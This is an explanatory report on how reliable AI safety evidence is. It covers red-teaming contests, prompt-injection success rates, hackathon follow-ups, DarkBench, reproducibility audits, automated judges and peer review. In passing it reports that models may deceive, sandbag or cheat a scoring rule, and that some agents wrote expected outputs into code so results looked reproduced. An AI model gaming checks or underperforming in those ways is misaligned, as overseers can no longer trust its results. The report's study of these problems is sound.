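Companies helped design the scenarios used to test their own models, which is an obvious conflict of interest, but the results do not look like simple favouritism. Amazon was one of those companies, and one of its models was among the weakest in the rerun. Staff from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), were also co-authors. A subtler bias is harder to rule out, because a company may suggest scenarios similar to those it already trains its models to handle.

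Outsiders can't check this. Gray Swan released its testing software but only 95 of the successful attacks, about 1% of the total. All 95 were against Qwen, and none worked on a closed model. Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models (those anyone can download), and the two government institutes received everything.

Keeping working attacks secret is reasonable because criminals could use them, but it means outsiders have to trust the judging. Developers that receive the attacks may also have an advantage in later tests, because training on them should improve a model's results against similar attacks, even if the model is no safer against new ones.

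### What newer rounds add

The models in both papers are now old, but the contests have continued. Anthropic says Gray Swan regularly runs new ones and updates its benchmarks to match. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a $300,000 challenge. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the challenge as aimed at AI agents.

Most of the recent published figures come from benchmarks built out of the regular contests. Gray Swan collects attacks that worked on several models and replays them on newer ones. Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts:

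| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | – | – | 9.2% |

Most other companies' models had attack success rates of 24% to 53% within 15 attempts. Anthropic left out every model that entrants had attacked in the contests, because the attacks fit those models too well. This makes the comparison fairer but omits some older models that people may still be using.

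Benchmarks like this one go out of date quickly. Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark from the 2025 contest by mid-2026, because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Entrants in the newer rounds kept finding attacks that worked, so those scores didn't mean the problem was almost solved.

A model's attack success rate can change a lot with the attack set. In July, Claude Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and the same model's rate was 4.8%. If the rate on the original 28 scenarios did not change, the nine new ones averaged about 13.5%.

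The new attacks and scenarios are the more likely explanation for the increase. The September test also turned on filters that passed some requests to an older model, which could explain part of the increase, but Anthropic found that this made little difference to the rates of the two Fable models.

A fixed set of attacks also leaves out those an attacker could develop by learning from the model under test. On the July benchmark, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. Shade succeeded in 7.0% of its attempts on the same model, and in 17.4% when the model answered without extended reasoning. The scenarios were different, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to tailor their methods to the target because real attackers do. Competition entrants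 have a reason to do this, since they must keep finding new attacks to win.

A company's own tests can reverse a benchmark's ranking of models. On the July benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, three versions of the same OpenAI model. In OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the average success rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The two tests used different attacks and counted attempts differently.

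Companies also decide which figures to publish and how to present them. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one published success rates for different numbers of attempts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 had become worse at blocking prompt injections, and that Anthropic disclosed this in the card "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

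### Contests that reward reports instead of break counts

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle for previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models it had just released. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) reports that the flaws OpenAI wanted to find included deception, cheating on a task's scoring rule, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Entrants presented their findings to a panel of judges.

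This design doesn't produce an attack success rate, because the judges assess findings and nobody counts the failed attempts. It can reveal kinds of failure that a contest with fixed targets would miss. Its published findings are also easier to check than those from Gray Swan's contests, because anyone can download the models and test exactly the same version.

The panel's standard was harder to check because, as Weedon notes, OpenAI asked for new vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew about. Weedon also calls for a public account of what the company did with the findings. OpenAI's options were limited because it had released the weights and can't withdraw or repair copies that people have already downloaded.

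Two exercises at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, show how much an event's design affects who takes part and what counts as a success. In 2023, visitors attacked eight companies' models in 50-minute sessions. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the event, reported in its *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* transparency report (2024) that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations on 21 topics, and that judges accepted 2,702 of these (15.5%) as successes.

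That rate is per conversation and covers topics from cybersecurity to misinformation, so it is not comparable with Gray Swan's rates per attempt. The short sessions spread the work across far more people than in the 2026 contest, where 50 entrants did most of it. The DEF CON figure is therefore a better guide to what a casual but interested visitor can do in under an hour than to what a determined attacker can do in three weeks.

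*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 exercise that paid for reports about OLMo, an open model made by the Allen Institute for AI. It had 495 participants. To earn a reward, an entrant had to convince a panel that the model's public documentation needed to change, for example because it did not mention a hazard. The panel came from OLMo's own safety programme, so the panellists were colleagues of the people responsible for the documentation.

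## What becomes of hackathon projects

The value of hackathon projects as evidence depends largely on whether anyone checks or extends them after the event. Researchers have followed up thousands of ordinary software hackathon projects, but nearly all the figures on AI safety hackathons come from their organizers.

### Follow-up of software hackathons

Hackathon teams often keep their code on GitHub, a code-sharing site that dates every saved change, or "commit", so researchers can see when a team stops working. *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) tracked 592 projects from 73 in-person hackathons held in April and May 2018, using GitHub data collected six months later.

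About 35% of the projects had at least one commit after the event. The share fell to 17% by the sixth day and to 3.6%, or about 21 projects, after five months. Yet 54% of the teams had written that they planned to continue.

Projects that won a prize at an event with few prizes tended to receive more work in the first week after the event. Over the following months, projects lasted longer if the team had varied skills that suited the task and planned to find users or funding. These are correlations, but they suggest that the projects judges prefer are not necessarily the ones that last.

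Lukas McIntosh and Caroline Hardin found a similar decline in a larger study of 11,889 projects from American hackathons in 2018 and 2019. Only 7% of the projects had any activity six months after the event, and about 77% of all commits came within the first week, according to the summary in *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (Wilson, 2021).

Other people may still use what a team has abandoned. Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off Events?*, examined 22,183 projects and found that 28.8% of the code files created at the hackathons had exact copies in other projects. More than half of the reused files appeared only in small projects, and 9% appeared in large ones. Reuse peaked soon after the event, then stayed at a low level for the rest of the two years the researchers examined.

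The 28.8% is a share of files, so it doesn't measure how many projects were useful to someone. The median reused file had 33 lines, and copying a small piece such as a login page doesn't show that the project worked. The method also misses files that people edited before reusing and ideas they rebuilt from scratch. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) includes a study of five teams in which about 70% of members intended to continue. None of them were due to take part in the continuation, but two groups with similar software each planned to take over a project.

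Commits are a weaker measure for research than for software, because a correct finding stays correct even if nobody updates the code. For AI safety hackathons, a better measure is how many reports lead to work that other researchers have reviewed.

### Apart Research's own figures

The most detailed figures come from Apart Research, mostly in appeals to donors. Around the start of 2024, it reported 19 events with 1,248 participants and 209 projects. By October 2026, its *About* page listed more than 50 events, 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects.

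After a hackathon, Apart invites some participants to its Studio, where they turn an idea into a research proposal, and then to a fellowship, where they turn the proposal into a paper. In November 2025, Apart Research gave these totals:

| Step | Length | Apart's count |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 48 hours | 45 events, over 5,000 participants |
| Reports submitted | – | 485 |
| Studio | 4 to 6 weeks | 45 people since December 2024 |
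| Fellowship | 4 to 6 months | 105 people |
| Peer-reviewed papers by fellows | – | 22 |
| Participants placed in jobs or other positions | – | 30 |

The share of hackathon reports that became papers cannot be calculated by dividing 22 papers by 485 reports, which gives 4.5%. Apart does not say how many of the 22 papers began at a hackathon, and some of the 485 reports were too recent to have gone through review. The steps also cover different periods, because the fellowship began in 2023 and the Studio in late 2024.

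The newer totals are hard to compare with these. The number of projects more than tripled in under a year, while events rose only from 45 to "50+". Recent events have been large, but Apart may also have changed what it counts, since the older figure is for "research reports" and the newer one is for "projects". Publications rose from 22 to more than 60, but Apart does not say how many of the 60 were peer reviewed.

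Apart has traced more closely what came of one hackathon, on failures in systems of several AI agents. The 21 submissions led to two workshop papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and two contributions to a report by the Cooperative AI Foundation. Apart chose this event to illustrate its success, so other hackathons probably produced less.

Organisers can also plan workshop appearances as part of a hackathon. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026), in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, describe a January 2026 event at which more than 500 participants submitted 70 projects. Apart coordinated the event with the organisers of a workshop, who then displayed posters from the top projects. Before teams started work at the biosecurity hackathon that April, its organisers asked another workshop to take three posters from the winning teams. Such a poster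 shows that the hackathon's judges liked a project, but it is not a separate check on the results.

Other organisers have published less. Yixiong, who helped organise an AI safety track at Georgia Tech, reports in *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* that 16 teams entered. He or she considered six projects solid or relevant and the rest "very noisy". The research group EleutherAI credits its Summer of Open AI Research, a longer programme, with at least four workshop papers, and says that many participants kept working for months after it ended. No independent study appears to have followed a full set of AI safety hackathon projects from entry to outcome.

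### How closely judges read the reports

For most hackathon reports, the judges are the only reviewers. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging at an Apart event in September 2026 that had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Apart suggested spending 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written feedback. Schipper read seven of eight assigned reports in one evening. Schipper also used a script to check the scores for consistency and found that the standard had slipped by three quarters of a level.

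Half an hour is enough to judge whether an idea is interesting and the method makes sense, but usually not to rerun an experiment. Sometimes there may be no code to rerun. For example, the submission form for Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), due to start on 11 December, requires only a PDF report.

### From a weekend report to DarkBench

DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, is Apart's best-known example of a hackathon project that became a reviewed paper. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write that the work originated in Apart's hackathons but don't say which one. The likely starting point is *Seemingly Human* (Park, Lu and Kran, 2024), a report from a 2024 hackathon on multi-agent security. The two works share two authors and several nearly identical definitions, and both call the AI model that labels the conversations the "Overseer".

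The weekend team wanted to know whether ChatGPT used "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users against their own interests. They took 500 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and sent the users' messages to two newer OpenAI models. An AI annotator then labelled every conversation for nine behaviours, such as encouraging friendship with the user or favouring OpenAI's products. The team looked at some of the labels, and most seemed right, but a few seemed wrong.

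The later paper kept the basic idea but rebuilt most of the experiment:

| | Weekend report | Reviewed paper |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | 500 shared conversations | 660 prompts written to provoke six behaviours |
| Models tested | ChatGPT and two OpenAI models | 14 models from five companies |
| AI annotators | One | Three, from different companies |
| Human labels | None, only an informal check | Three people labelled 1,680 examples |
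| Check for annotator bias | None | Compared each annotator's scores for its own company's models and for others |

The human labels show where the AI annotators are reliable. On sycophancy, which here means bending the truth to reinforce a user's views, the Gemini annotator agreed with the humans on 89% of examples. But sycophancy was rare, so two annotators who mostly answered "no" would have agreed on about 85% by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible:

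(0.89 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.27

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same annotator's kappa for harmful answers was 0.90. The weekend team could not have known which of their nine labels to trust. In the bias check, the Gemini annotator reported less brand bias in Google's models than the other two annotators did, which may also be a problem.

Kran and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at ICLR 2025, another leading machine learning conference. Apart says that only 1.8% of accepted papers were selected for talks. But peer review left at least one weak claim in the abstract, which says that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. A model's answers can't show what its developers intended.

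DarkBench is also an unusual case. Esben Kran, an author of both works, led Apart when the team wrote the weekend report, and Angela Lu, another author of the report, worked for the company that sponsored the event's computing. The report states that neither could judge the project or share in a prize. That protected the judging, but the team still had closer access to Apart's staff and support than most teams have. DarkBench's success is therefore weak evidence of how a team of outsiders would do.

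### What a weekend can establish

A weekend hackathon is long enough to show that something happens at least once. If a team finds a conversation in which a chatbot pretends to be human, anyone can read it and confirm that this happened. Similarly, a demonstration can prove that a tool works on at least one example.

Measuring how often a behaviour occurs is much harder, because it requires a representative sample and labels with a known error rate. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 2% of conversations, and an AI annotator catches 80% of these cases but also flags 5% of the other conversations by mistake. It would flag

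0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

of all conversations, over three times the true rate. A team that hasn't compared the annotator with human labels has no way to correct this. As in red-teaming, finding nothing proves less than finding something: if a perfect annotator found no cases in 500 random conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence).

The months of extra work on DarkBench did not fully solve this problem. Kran and colleagues found dark patterns in 48% of conversations on average, but they wrote the prompts to provoke these patterns. The weekend report's conversations were closer to ordinary use, although people may be more likely to share unusual chats. The rate also depends on the annotator. The main results give 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while other annotations in the appendix give 16% and 45% for the same two models.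 The Claude models have the lowest rates in both sets of annotations, so the comparison between companies is more reliable than the percentages.

AI tools let teams do more in a weekend, but checking the work still takes time. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), twelve AI researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce a research paper with AI assistants. They found the assistants useful for reviewing literature and carrying out plans, but struggled to verify and combine the output before the deadline. This was a small pilot with a far shorter deadline than a hackathon's. If teams have the same trouble over a weekend, AI will increase the number of reports faster than the number of checked results.

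### Research or recruitment?

Many people in the field value hackathons mainly as a way to find and train researchers. Apart Research largely agrees. It says it uses hackathons to "filter for talent" and describes dropping most participants after the early stages as a feature. It also spends much more per person on the later stages. Apart estimates that a hackathon for more than 300 people costs $12,500, or about $40 each, while each Studio place costs about $1,000 and each fellowship place about $5,000. Most of the support that turns an idea into a paper therefore comes after the hackathon.

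Many entrants are also beginners. AI Safety México reports that 65 people attended its hackathon and submitted 19 projects, and that none of them had published before. At a site in Colombia, only 2 of the 13 attendees who answered a survey had published AI safety work, according to *Running the Bogota hub*. Writing reports at such events may be good training even if the reports add little to what researchers know.

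The evidence that hackathons change careers is weak. Apart Research reports 30 placements from more than 5,000 participants, though it admits that it has tracked people at local sites poorly. One of the 30 is Sami Jawhar, a co-author of DarkBench, who according to Apart joined the evaluator METR largely because of a hackathon project. In an earlier appeal, Apart reported that 80% of participants considered the event at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. But people who spend a weekend on AI safety are already interested in it, and some would have entered the field anyway.

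Zac-HD argues in *EA Hackathon Projects* that almost all hackathon projects "die young" and that participants would achieve more by improving existing open-source software, which also teaches them engineering skills. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches.

Apart says it has more qualified applicants than it can support, so it could test the effect of its Studio by choosing at random among borderline applicants. It could then compare the later papers and jobs of the borderline applicants it accepted with those of the ones it turned away.

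## Audits of how well safety research can be reproduced

DarkBench passed peer review, which most hackathon reports never face. Readers often treat peer review as the line between reliable and unreliable evidence. A direct test of this would rerun random samples of reviewed and unreviewed safety papers and compare the results. The available audits address narrower questions, such as whether anyone has checked a result or whether a second set of reviewers would accept the same paper.

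### Independent checks in alignment papers

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, plans to draw at least 30 alignment papers at random from four research areas and have two people code each one. That study is still in progress. So far there is only a pilot, in which Navaie alone coded ten papers on five yes-or-no markers:

| Marker | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
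|---|---|---|
| Reports worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites an independent check of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

An independent check could be a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study. If none of n sampled papers cites one, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of papers that do has an upper limit of 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which is 27.8% for ten papers and 11% for 30. Navaie concludes that independent checking "cannot be common", but if a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

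The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in coding the papers. Only one person coded them, so it's unknown how often a second coder would have disagreed. Navaie was also arguing for a code of conduct that requires independent checks, so the coder had a reason to expect the result. In a separate audit of eight papers, coders agreed well (a kappa of 0.79), but that audit used different scoring rules.

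Even in a larger sample, papers would rarely cite replications of themselves, because other researchers usually test a claim after it is published. The paper on the winning defence from the 2017 contest would probably score zero on this marker, although two teams had broken that defence by April 2018. The marker therefore measures the checks that authors arrange before publication. To measure how much checking a claim eventually receives, researchers would have to search later literature for tests of it.

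### How often AI results can be reproduced

Much larger audits exist for AI research in general. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. For the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, the model recorded whether the authors shared code, used public data and documented five other things, such as their hardware. The researchers checked a random sample of 160 papers by hand. The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The improvement began before the conferences started introducing reproducibility checklists in 2019.

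Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they did not rerun any papers to get this figure. They took two rates from an earlier study in which researchers had reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data (86%) and 5 of 15 with open data only (33%). They then weighted these rates by the share of papers of each kind. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and about 27% had only data, so the estimate is

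0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64.

Papers that used private data add nothing to the total. The estimate uses the same two rates for every year, 86% (6 out of 7) and 33% (5 out of 15), so the whole increase comes from more sharing. These rates are based on only 22 reproduction attempts, and their 95% intervals are wide, at 49% to 97% for the first and 15% to 58% for the second. The 2024 estimate would be 35% using the low end of both intervals and 78% using the high end of both. Authors who shared their code when few others did may also have been unusually careful, in which case 86% would be too high for today's papers.

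Coakley and colleagues cite two larger studies. Collberg and Proebsting could run the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that shared it. Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing their algorithms from scratch and succeeded with 63.4%. Neither study was about safety, so at most they suggest what to expect of safety papers that use similar methods.

#### Software agents as checkers

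AI agents now make it possible to rerun many more experiments. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperDoctor*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. A language model lists a paper's experimental claims and plans a rerun for each claim it could test, with the reported number as the target.
2. An agent installs the authors' code and data and tries to fix whatever stops them from running.
3. The agent runs the experiment.
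4. A model compares the new number with the old one and records a match, a partial match or an error. It has no fixed threshold and considers how much such results normally vary.

The researchers tried the system on 40 papers that had released code and data. Ten were ICML papers chosen for talks or as "spotlights". The agents planned 167 checks on these, ran 132, and matched the reported number in 19 of those (14.4%). On ten papers written by AI systems, the agents ran only 18 of 86 planned checks but matched the reported number in 13 of those (72%).

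Lin and colleagues decline to read these figures as a quality ranking, which would make AI-written papers look far more reliable than some of the most highly rated work at a leading conference. Their other results support that caution. Across all 40 papers, reruns that involved training a model matched 11% of the time, compared with 39% for those that ran an already trained model and 49% for statistical analyses. A paper can therefore do badly because its experiments are hard to rebuild. Crashes also count as errors. Because the 132 checks came from only ten papers, a few poorly documented papers could account for many of the failures.

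Agents also fail to reproduce results for reasons unrelated to the paper. For *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. Each task gives an agent a paper with one figure removed and an hour to recreate that figure, on a smaller scale if necessary. Faraday, an agent they trained for this purpose, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks. All the agents worked from the same papers, so the differences between their scores came from the agents. Falck and colleagues also point out that papers omit many details of the original work, which anyone repeating it has to guess.

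A matching result can also be misleading. Faraday's rivals sometimes wrote the expected output into their code instead of implementing the method, which would reproduce a figure whether or not the finding was true. The 14.4% is best understood as a measure of how hard it is for an outsider to rerun a paper from what its authors released. That difficulty is still a problem for a safety team that wants to build on the result.

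### Faults in the safety tests themselves

A rerun can exactly reproduce a wrong result because it repeats any fault in the original test. In a typical safety test, researchers send a model a set of harmful prompts, often modified by an attack, and a second model judges which answers are harmful. Each step can introduce errors.

#### Small datasets and small choices

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. If researchers compare two models using a separate set of 150 prompts for each, and both success rates are near 50%, a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance.

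Technical choices that papers often don't report can matter as much. The researchers tested one Llama model with GCG, a well-known attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a prompt. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as numerical precision and the formatting around the user's message. Removing the system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) lowered it to 47%.

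#### Unreliable judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges' ratings with people's. The researchers attacked four models in five ways and used one automated judge to select answers that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the selected answers and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round. The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

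That comparison is hard on the judges, because the selection left out the obvious refusals that any judge would label correctly. But the answers a judge flags are the ones that count as successful attacks, so false alarms among them directly inflate the attack success rate. The inflation is worst for attacks that try many times. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. After 1,000 attempts on a model that never gives a harmful answer, the chance of at least one recorded success is

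1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

One of the attacks in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. An attack that makes more attempts can look stronger than others simply because the judge has more chances to mistake a failure for a success.

Judges also mistake harmful answers for harmless ones. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of a model's answers could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers a judge missed. A model that writes in such a style would look safer than it is.

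#### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) reduce safety to a pass or a fail. Under such scoring, a model that answers 2% of prompts with insults gets the same mark as one that answers 2% with instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% test only risks researchers already know about, and just 34% have documented blind spots, such as risks they leave out.

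Pass rates also don't reflect how often people ask for each kind of content. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a topic by that topic's share of real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful prompts and 15.2% of sexual ones, a threefold difference. In a public collection of chats, these topics made up 0.14% and 5.93% of use, so the expected failures are about 0.007% and 0.9% of all queries, about a 130-fold difference.

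Applying the paper's formula to its own inputs gives 0.9%, but the paper prints 0.12%. For violent content, the formula gives 0.15%, but the paper prints 1.15%. Two of its four worked figures are therefore wrong. Readers can find these errors by redoing the arithmetic, and they don't affect the counts of benchmarks.

Different benchmarks can also use the same name for different measurements. In Solanke's catalogue, "safety score" refers to keeping forbidden information secret in one benchmark and to a weighted measure of medical safety in another. AdvBench, one of the best-known datasets, has more than 2,600 citations but remains an unreviewed preprint. Beyer and colleagues criticise it for repetitive prompts and for including questions that not every developer would consider harmful, such as some about drugs. Peer review might have caught these faults before researchers adopted the dataset.

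#### Who maintains a benchmark

A benchmark can become less useful after publication, because later models may train on its questions or all score near the maximum. Solanke classed the code repositories of 137 of 195 benchmarks as stale. This suggests that most developers have stopped working on their benchmarks, although a fixed set of questions may need no new code.

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers, only one of whom regularly updated a benchmark. That developer gives each dataset an estimated expiry date, believing that a prompt is valid only until somebody shares it. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but never learned whether anyone used it and gave up.

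The participants who worked in industry said they assessed their own companies' systems with internal red-teaming, user logs and feedback, not published benchmarks. Li and colleagues recruited the five through their own contacts and social media, so the interviews can't show how common this is. If it is widespread, outsiders never see the tests that most influence product decisions, and audits of published benchmarks don't cover them.

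### When two committees judge the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees separately review about a tenth of submissions to see how much acceptance depends on who reviews a paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

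| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected disagreement if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The disagreement rate for 2021 understates the inconsistency because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%.

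Few of the disagreements seem to have been about errors. In 2021 the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted to accept it, unless somebody found a fatal flaw. Only four of the 203 disputed papers were rejected for that reason. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The remaining disputes were presumably about judgements of novelty, importance and how convincing the work was. The other papers may still have had serious flaws that no reviewer noticed.

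Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in reviewers' scores reflected opinions that other reviewers did not share. They also followed the papers for seven years. Scores had no significant relationship with later citations among 414 accepted papers, but among 680 rejected papers that they traced to a later outlet, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure influence, and AdvBench is an example of influential work with serious faults.

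#### Is review getting worse?

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) argue in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that growth has weakened review at ICLR, where the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 in 2023 to 40,458 for 2027. In their simulation, fitted to reviewers' first-round scores, new reviewers would accept 56% of the accepted papers again in 2023 and 47% in 2027, compared with 32% if papers were chosen at random. They attribute most of the latest year's decline in the quality of the accepted list to fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

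In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used final ICLR scores and found no robust trend from 2017 to 2025. Huang estimates that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers. Arbuzov and colleagues' results conflict with Huang's less than the two titles suggest, because they also find no trend in final scores over roughly the same years, and their sharpest decline came after Huang's data end.

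First-round scores are probably a better guide to what independent reviewers think than scores given after discussion. Reviewers of the same paper move closer together during discussion, but this may only be because they influence one another. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586. If discussion had made reviewers' judgments more accurate, the two committees' scores should have moved closer together too.

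### How much the label "peer-reviewed" tells a reader

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) shows that peer review does not reliably screen out known methodological problems, even at leading venues. The researchers examined all 72 papers involving language models that leading security and software engineering venues published in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls in areas such as data collection, prompting and evaluation. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. A pitfall does not always make a result wrong, and the researchers did not examine unreviewed papers, which might have had more.

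Comparing preprints with their published versions could show what peer review changes. Zhou and colleagues say most revisions are minor, which could mean either that the preprints were already sound or that reviewers missed their faults. The study that retested the Inverse Scaling Prize changed more than most, but one of its corrections followed a prize organiser's objection to the first preprint, so some of the change came from public criticism rather than peer review.

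Acceptance at a conference is evidence that other reviewers would also think well of a paper, though far from conclusive. The NeurIPS experiment allows a rough estimate of how strong that evidence is. In 2021, an average submission had a 23% chance of being accepted by a given committee. That chance was 49% if the other committee accepted it and 15% if the other committee rejected it. In the simulation of ICLR 2027, 58.5% of accepted papers belonged in the top 32% of submissions, compared with about 20% of rejected papers.

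The gap between reviewed papers and preprints is probably smaller than the gap between accepted and rejected papers, because most computer science preprints later appear in a reviewed venue. The figures also don't apply to system cards and evaluator reports, which nobody submits to a conference and which often describe tests that outsiders can't rerun.

These percentages describe what reviewers think of a paper, and reviewers seldom rerun the experiments. Peer review is therefore weak evidence that the reported numbers are right. A preprint whose results another team has reproduced from public code has passed a stricter check of its numbers than a conference paper whose experiments nobody has rerun.

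## Counts of preprints cited in AI policy

Officials who write rules for AI rarely have the time or equipment to rerun experiments, so they depend on other people's checks. Two studies give figures of about 40% for the use of preprints in AI policy, but the figures measure different things, and neither comes from documents that officials wrote.

### Comments to US regulators

When a US federal agency plans a new rule, it usually publishes a proposal, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also ask for comments when they only want information. Each proposal or request has its own file, called a docket. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined the evidence that commenters cited in 40 dockets from 10 agencies. The researchers assembled the comments as follows:

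1. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for eight terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", which gave 208 results.
2. They kept 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a guidance document or a report.
3. They gathered 13,698 comments and dropped the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.
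4. They removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns, files without readable text, and any reports or articles that commenters had attached. This left 2,664 comments.

One of the paper's statistical models lists only 26 dockets, so some of the 40 may have contributed no comments to the final analysis.

A language model then extracted the citations, and the researchers compared its output with their own annotations of 101 documents. About 80% to 82% of the citations it extracted matched one they had marked, and it found 81% to 90% of the citations they had marked. These errors affect the preprint share only if the model misses preprints more or less often than reviewed papers, which the researchers did not test.

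They sorted the citations by type, mostly with fixed rules based on web addresses and legal citation formats:

| Type of source | Citations | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government resources | 5,095 | 19% |
| Legal sources | 1,678 | 6% |
| News sites | 3,497 | 13% |
| University websites | 914 | 3% |
| Social media | 276 | 1% |
| Other websites | 9,716 | 37% |
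| Total | 26,540 | 100% |

Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints. The researchers classed each article as a preprint or as peer-reviewed on the day the comment arrived, so a preprint that a journal accepted a month later still counts as a preprint.

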